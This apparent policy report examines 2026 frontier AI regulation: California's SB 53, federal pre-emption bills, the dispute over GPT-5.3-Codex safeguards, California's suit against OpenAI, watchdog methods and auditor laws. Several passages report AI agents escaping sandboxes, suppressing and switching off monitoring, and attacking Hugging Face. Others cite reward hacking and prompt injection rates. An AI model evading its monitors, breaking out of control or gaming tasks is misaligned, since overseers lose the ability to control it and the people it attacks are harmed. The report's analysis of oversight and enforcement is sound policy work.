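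The act was due to take effect on 30 June. On 14 May, 35 days after xAI sued and before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that it removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit wasn't the only cause, since Polis had expressed doubts when he signed the original act and legislators had already postponed it once. Colorado had passed the country's first broad law on AI discrimination two years earlier, and its original requirements never took effect.

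The equal-protection argument would not work against SB 53, which has no rules about discrimination. But the case shows how a developer that ignores its critics can fight a law in court. xAI declared that it complied with SB 53 only a few months before it sued Colorado, so a company may accept a light duty in one state and sue over a more burdensome one in another. Careful developers can also sue, but doing so would embarrass a company that has publicly asked for regulation.

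### Federal pre-emption and the FRONTIER Act

Congress, unlike the president, can override state laws, because a valid federal law takes precedence over state laws that conflict with it. Lawyers call this pre-emption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state rules on developing AI models, with the override lasting three years. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that the draft turned the minimum for state legislation into a federal maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

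On 23 July the two introduced the part about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how people and companies use AI, protect minors, and apply their general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets.

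In exchange, the bill would have replaced SB 53 with something stronger in several respects:

- Large frontier developers would publish and follow a framework that met federal minimum requirements, which SB 53 lacks.
- A company could count as large with $50 million in revenue if it had also spent $1 billion on AI over three years. That would cover some well-funded laboratories that SB 53 mostly exempts, though not one that sold nothing.
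- Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt.
- Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

A critic who wanted only equal duties for every developer might well have accepted this deal. The objections were mostly about timing and permanence. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* pointed out that the bill would override state laws immediately and with no end date, while the system of licensed auditors would take years to set up. If Congress had passed the bill to take effect on 1 January 2027, officials would have had until the end of June just to write the minimum requirements for frameworks.

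In *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, who otherwise admired the bill, described a worse problem. The bill did not tie its pre-emption of state rules to the federal duties. If a company persuaded a court to strike down the disclosure rules, perhaps on free-speech grounds, the ban on state rules could survive, leaving neither California's law nor a federal law to replace it.

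### A floor and a ceiling

Trahan answered some of these objections on 19 November, when she released a summary of a revised bill that uses floor pre-emption. Under a floor, a federal rule replaces only weaker state rules on the same subject, whereas a ceiling replaces stronger ones too. For example, Parshall gives the July bill's deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours, and California has proposed cutting its own deadline to 48 hours. California could enforce the shorter deadline if the federal one were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

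| State rule | Deadline with a 72-hour federal ceiling | Deadline with a 72-hour federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| California now: 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| New York: 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| California as proposed: 48 hours | 72 hours | 48 hours |
| A state with no rule | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The two columns differ only for a state that wants to go further. A ceiling therefore does little harm at first, but more each year as the technology changes and states can't respond. A floor lets California's laws keep leading other states to follow.

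A federal floor also requires someone to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. That is easy if the two differ only in their deadlines. It is much harder if a state requires reports within 48 hours but only when someone has been hurt, while the federal rule allows 72 hours and requires no injury. Trahan hasn't released the full text, and her summary leaves many questions for courts to settle.

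Industry groups would prefer a single national rule. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued at a panel on 1 December that states may define AI products differently and impose conflicting requirements. He gave the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal information needed to do so. He also warned that smaller businesses might leave states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

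CCIA's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. In the same analysis, he counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted.

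These figures cover AI laws of every kind, so they are a poor guide to frontier safety laws. Three states have passed frontier safety laws, which are broadly similar, and a company that trains models with more than 10²⁶ operations can afford lawyers to read all three. Small businesses don't train such models. Schruers's argument is stronger where it overlaps with the case for a level playing field, since one national rule would give every American developer the same duties. But that is a reason for a strong federal law, and a federal floor would provide one wherever the states hadn't already gone further. At the same panel, Butler suggested that Congress match the strongest protections the states have passed, which would give companies little reason to complain about a patchwork of state laws.

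### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Trahan may now advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The bill would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps build its successors.

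H.R. 9925 has not moved since the House referred it to committee in July. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and Trahan will have to introduce the revised version as a new bill. Most legislation needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. President Trump, whose administration asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. Losing Obernolte would make all of this harder.

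None of the three speakers on the December panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive federal law within a year. States may move sooner, since Democrats also took full control of six more state governments. For at least the next year, the binding American rules for frontier developers will probably be state laws, which the administration opposes and Congress might override.

### Running both campaigns

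Suppose a law takes two years to win and then has a one-in-ten chance each year of being struck down, gutted or overridden by something weaker. Over ten years, including the two spent winning it, the law would be in force for between five and six on average. The one-in-ten chance is invented, but Colorado's act did not survive long enough to take effect, and Utah's bill never became law. In the remaining years, safety would depend on what developers choose to do and what critics can persuade them to do.

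So a campaign for legislation can't replace criticism of companies, at least while laws take two years and can be lost in a few weeks. But a group with four staff members may still do more good by working only on Trahan's bill, provided someone else is reading the companies' safety reports.

The wait also affects what critics should ask for. A careful developer that agrees to delay a model while a bill is in committee may never get the law that would put its competitors under the same rules. If critics instead ask it to publish more or admit outside evaluators, it gives up less, and legislators get a working example to copy. Pressing less careful developers can help a bill too, because every company that adopts a practice voluntarily has one less reason to fight a law that requires it.

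## What happens when a developer is accused of a breach

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the watchdog's argument that OpenAI's own framework required special safeguards for a model this capable and that the company didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. The two sides mostly disagree about how to read one table.

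### One table, two readings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates models by how dangerous their abilities are. A model has High capability in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by finding and exploiting useful software flaws automatically. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework's main table describes the risk and lists the safeguards for each rating.

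In the safeguards column for High cybersecurity, OpenAI promised to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The entry sets no further condition for this requirement. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging research or hiding what it can do.

The risk column beside it does include a condition. OpenAI described models that could get past its sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". It defined this capability as being able to carry out a long series of actions without a human directing them, enough for something like a major cyberattack.

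The Midas Project relies on the safeguards column and argues that a High rating alone triggers the safeguards. OpenAI reads the two columns together and argues that a model must have both a High rating and long-range autonomy. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy and therefore didn't require extra safeguards.

The choice between these readings nearly decides the case, because OpenAI has conceded most of the facts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had been monitoring its internal use of Codex models for five months, but asynchronously, so the monitoring couldn't stop harm as it happened. OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it shows that its safeguards are sufficient. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI has nearly admitted that it failed to meet a requirement, while on OpenAI's own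 reading no requirement applied. The disputed entry also concerns use inside the company, so the public release that prompted the complaint is largely irrelevant.

OpenAI's reading has some merit. The framework's main text calls for safeguards that minimise "the associated risk", which is the risk described in the neighbouring column, including autonomy. A company has little reason to guard against a danger that requires a second ability the model lacks.

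Other parts of the framework count against OpenAI. The entry for High capability in cybersecurity includes misalignment safeguards and the one for biology does not, which suggests that cyber ability alone is reason enough to require them. Long-range autonomy also has its own entry in a separate list of less well understood risks, where the suggested safeguard is a misalignment report for models rated High in any category. If the cybersecurity entry depended on autonomy as well, it would add little to that one. In 2025, before anyone had a stake in the question, ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* took the plainer reading and listed misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber capability, though with the word "probably".

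OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and admitted it could give the impression that the safeguards applied regardless of how autonomous a model was. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it also has to be right about what the model can do, and it admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, an existing benchmark, and on the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Awkwardly for OpenAI, the system card also reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. That shows the model can keep working for a long time under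 expert supervision, which falls well short of running an attack without people.

However, OpenAI treated its uncertainty in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had High cyber ability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed that the model fell short on autonomy even though it couldn't measure that properly either.

### Why a court might never reach the table

California's SB 53 binds a company to its frontier AI framework, and two OpenAI documents could qualify. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was public by late May 2026, OpenAI designates that document as its framework under the law and describes the *Preparedness Framework* as its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires. It is unclear whether the newer document already applied in February. If it did, the disputed table may never have been legally binding, and the state would have to argue instead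 that OpenAI had misled the public about its practices.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* would also be much harder to breach. In it, OpenAI commits to "appropriate" safety measures tailored to each model and calls most of its risk tiers for loss of control exploratory. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has one document for regulators and a more demanding one for itself.

The act's compute threshold is another obstacle. OpenAI has not published a compute figure for GPT-5.3-Codex, and by Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5, from the same family, may have fallen below the threshold. The state might have to get the figure from OpenAI before it could show that the law applied.

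It is hard to predict how a judge would treat the ambiguity, because a safety framework is neither a contract nor a statute and no court has interpreted one. Courts often read an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they tend to give laws that impose penalties a narrow reading, which would favour OpenAI.

The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that the alleged breach was "especially embarrassing" because the act requires so little. A company chooses its own plan, may change it, and only has to follow it and be honest about it. OpenAI could have added the words "and long-range autonomy" to its table the day before the release, then taken up to 30 days to publish the change with its reasons. Instead, it put a note in the system card. Changing the table would have ended the complaint without making anyone safer, so developers may benefit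 more under this law from careful legal work than from careful engineering.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. By late November 2026, it had announced no action on the complaint, and the state had not said whether OpenAI complied.

### What a breach could cost

The Midas Project could not take OpenAI to court under SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, only the Attorney General can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports but can't fine anyone.

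The European Commission has had far stronger powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and order the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent is higher once turnover passes €500 million, which is close to the threshold above which California treats a developer as large.

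Anthropic's annual revenue rate reportedly reached $65 billion in the summer of 2026, or about $5.4 billion a month. The table assumes a company that earns revenue at that rate for a full year and would lose $54 million by holding a model back until its safeguards were ready. That loss is 1 per cent of one month's sales, a percentage invented for this example.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
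| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1.95 billion (3 per cent) |
| Equivalent in revenue | 8 minutes | 11 days |
| What would outweigh a gain of $54 million | 55 violations, all proven and fined at the maximum | A 3 per cent chance of the maximum fine |

On these numbers, the expected penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is smaller than the gain, even if the state is certain to catch it. The EU's maximum fine would outweigh the gain even if the chance of it were small. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a fine of a tenth of that size would have to be 28 per cent likely to offset the gain. Fast growth also weakens the EU fine, because the maximum is based on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue rate at the end of 2025 was below $9.3 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not have exceeded about $280 million. To be deterred, the company would have had to expect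 an almost one in five chance of that fine.

Nobody knows how a court would count violations under SB 53. One release without the required safeguards could count as one violation, or as one for each missing safeguard or each day of use. Fortune reported that the Codex complaint might expose OpenAI to millions of dollars in penalties. Even 20 violations would cost a company of Anthropic's size less than three hours of revenue.

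### The case California did bring

In September 2026 Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over a different matter, the Hugging Face break-in. At the end of the month he served the company with a subpoena that also covered its other cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information.

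California sued OpenAI on 16 November. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and one for public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. None of the press accounts mentions a claim under SB 53, so the state's first big case against a frontier developer over loss of control seems to rest on much older laws rather than the one written for the purpose.

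The allegations still resemble the Midas Project's. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI had already admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. It also told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had made public, according to the state's complaint as reported in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The company reported these cases itself, and most may not have involved an attack on anyone.

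The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. That is very close to the danger in the disputed table. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) had already linked the break-in to the February argument over the same safeguard. The break-in involved later, stronger models, so it can't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the autonomy OpenAI denied, but it does make OpenAI's February decision look less prudent. For Astra, a later model, OpenAI introduced monitoring across all agentic uses, including training and evaluation, with a security response that can interrupt risky activity.

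The older laws suit the state better in some ways. They don't depend on what OpenAI promised in a framework, or on whether anyone was hurt in the way SB 53's incident list requires. The state can ask the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted once against each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled. Counted that way, 100,000 misled customers would mean $250 million for one defendant, 250 times the most that SB 53 allows for a single violation. No court has ruled on any of this, and the state may not be able to prove it.

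### Tips, press reports and suspicion

OpenAI's critics discovered the February problem by comparing two public documents. A breach that leaves no trace in public documents would be much harder to find. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted this before the act took effect, arguing that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly criticizes the act for creating no dedicated regulator and requiring no independent audits.

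Bonta's office seems to have anticipated the problem. By November 2025 he had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). In the Codex dispute, technical staff could help judge whether the model can act alone for long periods, since its developer says it has no good test for this. But the office also has to enforce the rest of California's law, and nobody there is assigned to read every framework and system card.

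Insiders could fill some of the gap. Under SB 53 a developer may not stop a covered employee from reporting a serious danger to the public or a breach of the act, as ZwillGen explains. But late amendments to the bill narrowed the protection to employees whose job is assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. At OpenAI that would probably include the people who judged GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, but it might exclude an engineer on another team who noticed an agent switching off a monitor.

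California's general whistleblower law protects the engineer, like other employees, when reporting what they reasonably believe is a breach of any statute. SB 53 adds protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Its narrow definition of a covered employee matters most here, because so much dangerous conduct falls outside the act. Covered employees can sue if the company retaliates, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier* (2025) notes that they can win only court orders and legal fees. That may not be enough for someone deciding whether to risk a well-paid job at a frontier laboratory. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI discouraged its staff from speaking up about safety, and OpenAI has yet to answer in court.

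Critics and supporters of the act both tend to reply that disclosure was only meant as a first step. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the act a first step in the same document that lists its failings, and quotes Governor Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". After the break-in, Senator Wiener told KQED (*How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*) that he still thought the law was strong, that he had needed a bill the governor would sign, and that the work wasn't finished. Singer and colleagues' Carnegie report, *Trust but Verify*, likewise calls the act a first step, in which public bodies verify what the companies disclose.

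The Codex complaint partly supports this. OpenAI published its framework, its model's rating and the weakness of its monitoring, and a small group of outsiders was able to assemble an accusation from them in five days. But OpenAI published the framework before SB 53 existed and already released system cards routinely, so what the law added was to make a broken promise a possible offence. No public body has publicly checked the claim. From January 2027 the Attorney General must report each year on what whistleblowers have told him, but only in anonymised totals, so outsiders still won't learn which company a tip was about.

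### Whom the authorities have pursued

No authority has announced a penalty against any developer under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The Attorney General has brought no known case under SB 53. The Commission sent requests for information in August 2026, the month its powers began. Providers have to answer these requests, but the requests aren't accusations, so they can't show whether the Commission will be as strict with careful developers as with laggards. The other formal steps against frontier developers are based on different laws.

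| Step | Date | Subject | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California investigation | January 2026 | Sexual images made with Grok without consent | xAI |
| California investigation, subpoena and lawsuit | September to November 2026 | Break-ins and loss of control | OpenAI |
| Inquiry led by Iowa for 15 states | By October 2026 | Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI |
| Federal Trade Commission probe | By the end of September 2026 | Possible dangers to consumers across the industry | Anthropic, OpenAI and others |

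Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes the federal probe as the first official US enforcement action to deal with rogue AI agents. At least eight other states are suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT has done to its users, which is a separate matter from catastrophic risk.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major lab has identified. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar breakouts and California has sued neither. OpenAI also ranks among the better developers on the Future of Life Institute's index. California is using OpenAI's own disclosures against it, which could lead rivals to disclose less.

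The break-in at Hugging Face was by far the most serious of those made public. The state says about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and announced it before OpenAI had connected it to its own testing. The state also says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. A short-staffed regulator that had to choose one case would probably have chosen this one.

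Enforcement has therefore been uneven, and it has followed visible harm more closely than how careful each developer is. xAI came under investigation for images that anyone on its social network could find, and OpenAI for an attack that its victim made public. Nobody has announced any step against xAI over its thin safety documents, or against DeepSeek under SB 53, which probably doesn't cover the company. Bonta's office says it is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law, but so far it has publicly subpoenaed only OpenAI over a break-in.

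## Who watches developers once a law is in force

No California official has the job of reading every framework and transparency report that SB 53 requires. Small nonprofits, bloggers, academics and journalists do most of that reading, and they have to decide which developer's documents to read first.

### Reading, reporting and complaining

A watchdog group checks a developer by listing the promises in the developer's framework, looking for evidence about each one in the company's transparency reports, and comparing both with anything else it can learn about the company's conduct. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex came from this kind of check. The work is slow because a leading developer's system card can run to well over a hundred pages, and the company may publish several in a year.

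Someone outside the companies also has to keep old versions of their frameworks, because SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change but lets the company judge first what counts as material. The Midas Project's site Watchtower records changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. METR has compared what the leading developers' frameworks contain. AI Lab Watch, whose blog faulted xAI's framework, was largely the work of one researcher.

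SB 53 created a channel for the public to report potential critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the signing announcement from Governor Newsom's office. A report must give the incident's date, describe what happened and explain why it qualifies. The act requires the office to review reports from developers but only permits it to review reports from the public.

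Few outsiders will have anything to report, since most incidents happen inside a company. Victims are the most likely exception. Hugging Face could have reported the July attack, although the act's narrow definition might have excluded it. Reporting to the state also gives critics no publicity, because the office will publish only anonymised totals, so a group that wants to embarrass a developer has to publish the evidence itself.

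Insiders know more than outsiders, but SB 53's extra whistleblower protection covers only some safety staff. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit, runs a service that lets employees ask outside experts questions anonymously before deciding whether to speak out. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel for insiders in November 2025.

The EU's AI Act has two further routes, but a watchdog group can't use either directly. Article 89 lets a company that builds products on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the rules. Such a company may notice missing or incorrect documentation, but its own product depends on the provider, so it may not want a quarrel. It is also more likely to complain about documentation than about the risk of a biological weapon.

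Under Article 90, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground could matter for developers whose models fall below the compute thresholds. If DeepSeek offered a model in the EU that matched the leading models with a fraction of their training compute, the panel could ask the Commission to consider classifying it as a systemic-risk model. A watchdog group could contribute most by giving panel members good evidence.

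### Two developers and one tired reader

Groups with few staff can't check every developer, so instead of choosing which company to press, they have to choose which one to check. A group that reads whatever is available will catch the developer that publishes the most.

In another invented example, Developer A makes 40 promises that an outsider could check, publishes evidence on all of them, and breaks two (5 per cent). Developer B makes eight promises, publishes evidence on only half of them, and also breaks two (25 per cent). If B's broken promises are as likely as its others to have published evidence, a watchdog group that reads everything will find one of the two on average. The same list of 40 practices that a careful developer would follow applies to both. A has promised all 40, and B has promised eight of them.

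| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable promises | 40 | 8 |
| Promises broken | 2 | 2 |
| Breaches the group expects to find | 2 | 1 |
| Share of promises broken | 5% | 25% |
| Practices followed, out of 40 | 38 | 6 |

B breaks its promises five times as often as A and follows less than a sixth as many of the practices, but a journalist who counted the known breaches would write that A had broken twice as many promises as B. If B published evidence only on promises it had kept, the group would find no breaches by B, and B would look even better.

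The group would use its time better by starting with B than with A. Suppose each promise takes an hour to check and the group has 20 hours. If it reads only A, it expects to find one breach. If it first checks the four promises on which B has published evidence, then spends 16 hours on A, it expects to find 1.8. But the group would have to suspect beforehand that B was careless, and after four hours it runs out of B's evidence to read. Every additional hour goes to A, so the longer the group works, the larger A's share of the breaches it finds.

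A common checklist does the most to correct this, because the group asks both companies about the same 40 practices whether or not they promised them. But somebody has to choose the items, and developers will dispute the choice, as Mistral did in its complaint about the Future of Life Institute's index.

Rates are fairer than counts, but a developer can inflate its rate by promising very little. A company that made one easy promise and kept it would score 100 per cent, ahead of A's 95. A published rate therefore needs the number of promises beside it, and preferably the result on the common list.

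The group can also report missing promises and missing evidence as findings. For A it would report 38 practices followed and two promises broken. For B it would report three promises kept, one broken, four without evidence and 32 practices that B never promised to follow. B in fact kept three of the four promises that lack evidence, but the group can't see that, so it should write "no evidence" and avoid implying that B broke them. B then has a reason to publish more, because evidence on those four would show that it kept three and broke only one.

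The remaining remedy is to settle the order of review in advance. A group that studied one of nine developers in depth each month, in a fixed rotation, would reach each of them every nine months, but each would know when its turn was coming. If the group instead drew a name by lot every month, no company could prepare, but each would have a 24 per cent chance of escaping review for a year ((8/9)¹²). Shuffling all nine names at the start of each round would guarantee every company one review per round. But a company reviewed early could relax until the round ended, and one drawn first in one round and last in the next would go 17 months between reviews. Any such schedule also needs spare hours for events like the Hugging Face break-in, which should not wait seven months for OpenAI's turn.

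### Rating every developer at once

The AI Safety Index already assesses all the companies it covers at the same time, twice a year, using a common list of 37 indicators. Ten are about information sharing, nine about current harms, six about risk assessment, and four each about safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance and accountability. The Future of Life Institute collects public documents and survey answers, and its seven volunteer reviewers then grade each company in each of the six areas. They grade against absolute standards, decide for themselves how much weight each indicator deserves, and write justifications. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

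Anthropic's B+ for information sharing was the highest grade any company received in any area in July 2026. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, which concerns the danger of losing control of very capable AI. Mistral failed five of the six areas.

In its index, the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no published safety framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Z.ai had promised to publish a framework when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed them, so a group that checked only the Seoul promises would have caught Z.ai and missed the other two.

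An index that gives credit for publishing has the opposite bias from a count of breaches. Ten indicators cover information sharing, so a company might climb the ranking mainly by publishing more. The published grades suggest that this effect is small. If each company is ranked by the equal average of its other five grades, the only change is that Alibaba overtakes Z.ai. This test can't remove the bias completely, though, because reviewers also need published evidence to judge how well a company assesses its risks.

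The index is better for comparing companies than for catching wrongdoing. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI's C doesn't reflect the worst incident of the year. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use. The panel also has political ties, since one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53. The institute can't compel companies to answer its survey. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a reply, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

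Outsiders can test the models themselves instead of relying on the companies' documents. Late in 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which runs 17 benchmarks on models from many developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports their rates of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 per cent of the time and two Anthropic models 4.1 per cent, against 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

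Google had the best results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers compromised its Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3 per cent for an open Nvidia model. A different Google model came near the bottom on the other test, which is a good reason not to reduce a tracker like this to one score.

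Outsiders can run tests of this kind on a developer that publishes nothing, as long as they can use its models. The tests can't reveal whether a company delays releases, protects its whistleblowers or monitors its own use of unreleased models. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings, but it is also developing benchmarks with Nvidia, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Readers should know about these ties, though they don't show that OpenAI's good result is wrong.

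### Handing the work to auditors

Professional auditors could take over much of the checking, with access that watchdog groups will never have. California took a first step on 9 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported.

AB 1405 requires people who audit an AI company's internal controls for compliance with state law to register with California's Government Operations Agency. SB 813 adds a higher tier of independent verification organisations, auditors that the agency designates as experts in assessing AI risks. A group that reads public documents on its own initiative probably doesn't have to register, because SB 813 defines an auditor as someone who does the work on behalf of a third party.

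Nine days after signing both laws, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. A legal briefing on Mondaq sets out the new dates.

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline under the governor's order |
|---|---|---|
| Agency publishes criteria for verification organisations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Agency opens the auditor registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Unregistered people may no longer sell or carry out these audits | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

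The briefing also gives 1 May 2027 for the registry in one passage, but December fits better with its statement that the order brought some deadlines forward by about a year.

Auditors may not take on an audit if they have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. The rules are looser for auditors who want to work for a company they audit. An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred them from doing so within 12 months of the audit, but the enacted version, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor could therefore start negotiating for a job the day after signing the report.

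The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Watchdog groups may spend some of their time monitoring auditors.

The company being assessed pays the verification organisation. The organisation may charge reasonable market rates but may not accept terms that tie payment to the result, according to the enacted text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). This rules out paying directly for a favourable result, but the auditor still wants the company to hire it again next year. METR, a nonprofit, faces the same problem. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, CalMatters reported. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI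 and relied on a model from the same family as the attackers, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. An investigator who refused such help would have had to find the money elsewhere or do a smaller investigation.

There is good evidence from another industry that what auditors report depends on who chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 per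 cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. AI auditors would also have a harder task, since measuring smoke is easier than judging whether a model could escape its developer's control.

California's advisers proposed something similar in November. They recommended that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer hire their own, and that it revoke the licences of auditors that lose their independence or expertise. They also suggested a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service. All of these measures need new legislation.

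### What stays voluntary

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires developers to hire an auditor. The main incentive to do so is legal. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the fact that it was audited under SB 813's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq's briefing, the exact meaning of this wording is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

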